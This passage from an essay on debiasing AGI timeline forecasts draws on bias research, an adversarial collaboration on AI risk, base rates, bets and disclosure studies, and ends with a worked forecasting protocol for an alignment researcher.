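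A smaller gap doesn't prove that the predictions became more accurate, because both sides could agree on a wrong figure. The exercise also seems to work less well when people care more about the outcome. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried it with 468 law students, and it reduced bias in their predictions of the judge's decision but not in their views about a fair settlement. They report that other researchers failed to get the same result with practising lawyers in real cases. Those researchers suspected that people resist the exercise when they are more deeply invested in the outcome.

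An alignment researcher is more like the practising lawyers than the students. Unlike a plaintiff's lawyer, though, she doesn't know which way her bias runs, because she has motives for predicting both early and late dates. She should list reasons why AGI might arrive well before her median date and reasons why it might arrive well after.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

An opponent will usually find better objections to a forecast than the forecaster can. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes in detail one that the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023.

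The Institute recruited 22 people. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also met an opponent on a video call where each had to summarise the other's view.

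| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but little of that came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

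The participants could summarise each other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Both groups also thought powerful AI was very likely to arrive this century, so they weren't mainly disagreeing about that. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as one possible explanation, along with differences in worldview that are hard to put into words. They had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so a mixed group of alignment researchers might change its forecasts more.

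Scientists in adversarial collaborations report somewhat more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Experiments could inform most of these disputes, but they can't test forecasts about the year 2100. For AI timelines, the main benefit of the method is probably a list of what would change each person's mind.

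### Starting from base rates

The two groups also started from different base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what happened to other large mammals when humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

A base rate gives a forecaster a starting point before she considers the evidence she likes. The difficulty is in choosing the cases. Suppose she knows only that researchers have tried to build AGI for *n* years without success. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives the chance that they succeed in the next *m* years:

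*Chance = m / (n + m + 1)*

If a researcher counts from 1956, when AI became a field, there have been 70 years without AGI, and the chance of AGI in the next four years is 4/75, or about 5%. If she counts from 2012, when the current approach took off, the chance is 4/19, or about 21%. A sceptic will find 1956 the natural starting date and an enthusiast will prefer 2012, so motivated reasoning can still influence the result. Calculating both at least shows how much the estimate depends on the starting date.

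The best evidence for using base rates comes from training forecasters. In a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training, which included the use of base rates, made people's forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. The training also covered other skills, so base rates account for only part of the improvement. Most of the questions resolved within a year. Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that experts can beat simple base rates on some questions even 25 years ahead, though with much less accuracy than over two years. Base rates also failed badly for AI in 2022, when superforecasters who expected little change were further from the truth than the experts. A researcher should start from base rates and then say what evidence moved her away from them.

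### Near-term forecasts that bear on the long-term one

Forecasts that resolve within months can give a researcher the regular feedback that predictions of AGI's arrival don't. She can write down twenty of them, score them and see which way she tends to err. But in the survey of AI forecasts for 2025, people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late were about equally accurate a year ahead, so a good score doesn't show that her AGI date is right. To test that date, she would need to pick questions whose answers would change it.

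Rosenberg and colleagues considered about 250 ideas in their search for questions whose answers would bring opponents' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and many advances in what AI can do were weak tests, even though people argue about these topics constantly.

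METR had more success with a narrower question. In a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people who forecast AI, it asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, counting both greater computing power and better algorithms.

| Median forecast | AI forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
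| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about speed. But both groups thought they would learn little from seeing AI beat people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. Even when respondents assumed that progress had become ten times as fast, they still disagreed about effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The medians come from so few people that they could easily change, but they suggest that good tests of when AI will speed up research are easier to find than good tests of what happens next.

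### Bets

A bet penalises people for stating a probability they don't believe, and requires them to agree on exactly what they are predicting. It does less to correct sincere bias. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment in which students played the prosecutor or defence lawyer in a criminal case and could earn 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's decision. The prize did not remove their bias towards their own side. Unlike a prize, a bet also requires finding someone who disagrees, and that person's willingness to accept is a warning that the forecast may be wrong.

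The winner of a bet on a distant or catastrophic event may also be unable to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a bet on human extinction. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by 2030.

However, the arrangement is partly a loan. If Yudkowsky could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189 in thirteen years. The bet would then be worth taking for anyone who thought the chance of extinction was above about 6%, so accepting it doesn't show whether he thought it was 10% or 90%. Bets on next year's milestones mostly avoid this problem. An employee of an AI company should still avoid betting on anything she has confidential information about.

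### Writing down a forecast before talking

Discussion can make a group more confident without making it more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as geography and crime, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. When students could see other people's answers, their guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined guess did not improve.

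Researchers in a group can each write down a forecast before hearing anyone else's, then discuss their reasons and forecast again, keeping both sets of answers. This takes little time, but it can't make their forecasts independent if they have read the same essays for years. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the events that both groups said would change their minds most was their own peers changing theirs. A community can be slow to react if its members are all waiting for each other.

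Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting two forecasts, one based only on their own analysis and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. Anyone who combines forecasts can then use the first and avoid counting the same influential person's opinion many times.

### Disclosing interests

Disclosure can backfire, even though it seems obvious that a researcher who owns shares in an AI company should mention them when she gives a forecast. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, after hearing suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive.

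The guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had raised it, so their guesses were less accurate. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned.

The effect may be weaker for alignment researchers, since most of them want their forecasts to be right, whereas the advisers were paid to mislead strangers. But their listeners, like the guessers, still have to work out how much to correct for a conflict of interest. Someone who learns only that a researcher owns shares in her employer can't tell whether to move her forecast date by one year or ten. To help listeners work out a correction, she should disclose her shares, give her past forecasts, name the people she relied on and say what evidence she is withholding.

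### Separating probability from priority

Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument gives a researcher a good reason to prepare first for early AGI, but her stated timeline can change a lot if she infers her probability from her plans. Suppose she believes the following at the end of 2026. The third column is her estimate of how much good an extra year of her work would do in each case.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Value of a year's work | Probability × value | Share of total |
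|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2031 | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 2032 to 2041 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 30% |
| After 2041 or never | 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10% |

The early case accounts for 60% of the good she can expect to do, so it makes sense to spend most of her time on it. Her median date is still the end of 2041. But if a journalist asks for her timeline and she bases her answer on how she spends her time, she may say there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. If that 60% is spread evenly over the five years, her stated median becomes early 2031, more than ten years earlier than before, without any new evidence.

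The same confusion can also make forecasts later. A researcher who thinks nobody could do much in five years might value her work in the early case at only 0.5. The early case would then account for 11% of her work's expected value, and she might start treating early AGI as less likely than her original 20%.

### A protocol for one forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 an alignment researcher at an AI company thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Before mentioning this to anyone, she writes a dated note containing:

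1. A definition, such as AI that can do any job people do entirely on a computer, as well as a good professional and at no greater cost, and the name of someone outside the company who will judge whether it exists.
2. A probability for each year, for example 15% by the end of 2027, 32% by 2028, 47% by 2029 and 60% by 2030, with further figures for 2035 and 2045.
3. Her shares, her reputation, what her friends believe, and which answer she would be relieved to hear.
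4. Her main evidence, including what she can't publish, and whose forecasts she has relied on.
5. The strongest reasons she can find for a much earlier date and for a much later one.

An alignment researcher who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2030 can start by estimating how likely that is, because people lean further towards the answer they want when they predict an outcome than when they estimate its probability. If her estimate is 60%, she can then compare it with the base rates of 21% and 5%. To get from 21% to 60%, her evidence must be almost six times as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. From 5%, it must be 28.5 times as probable. If she can't point to evidence that strong, 60% is too high.

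Next she sends the definition, without her number, to four people: a colleague on another team, a former employee with no shares, a forecaster with a good public record, and an economist who expects AGI much later. They reply separately with 55%, 40%, 25% and 15%, a median of 32.5%. She shares all the evidence she is allowed to, and they answer again with 55%, 45%, 35% and 20%, a median of 40%. She has seen things that the outsiders haven't, so she doesn't have to adopt their median, but she can't show that her judgement is better than theirs. She writes down 50%, the midpoint between their 40% and her own 60%.

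She also decides in advance what would change this number. Her main test is whether independent evaluators find by the end of 2027 that AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. She thinks there is a 40% chance of this. If it happens, she will raise her forecast to 80%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 30%. The two must average out to her present forecast, and they do:

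*0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%*

A researcher can catch a common form of motivated reasoning by averaging the forecasts she would make after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. The average should match her current forecast. If she is at 50% now, and would rise to 80% after a success she considers 40% likely but stay at 50% after a failure, the average is 62%. She should either say 62% now or accept that a failure should lower her forecast. She can also make twenty smaller forecasts for the next six months, ask a colleague to score them, and use the results to correct her later forecasts, though only slightly at first.

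Finally, the researcher checks which decisions depend on her forecast. She is choosing between three projects, so she estimates how valuable each would be if AGI arrives by 2030 and if it arrives later.

| Project | Value if by 2030 | Value if later | Expected value at 30% | At 50% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the monitoring of current models | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
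| Develop a new theory over ten years | 2 | 12 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Build tests for hidden goals, with usable results every year | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The tests for hidden goals are the best choice at any probability between 40% and 67%. She would choose them at both her original 60% and her revised 50%, so she can start work without settling the difference. She also keeps paying into her pension, because she loses little by doing so if AGI comes early and benefits greatly if it doesn't. At the end of 2027 she will look at the month-long projects again. If AI has beaten the human researchers, her forecast rises to 80% and she should switch to monitoring. If it hasn't, her forecast falls to 30% and the ten-year theory becomes the better choice.
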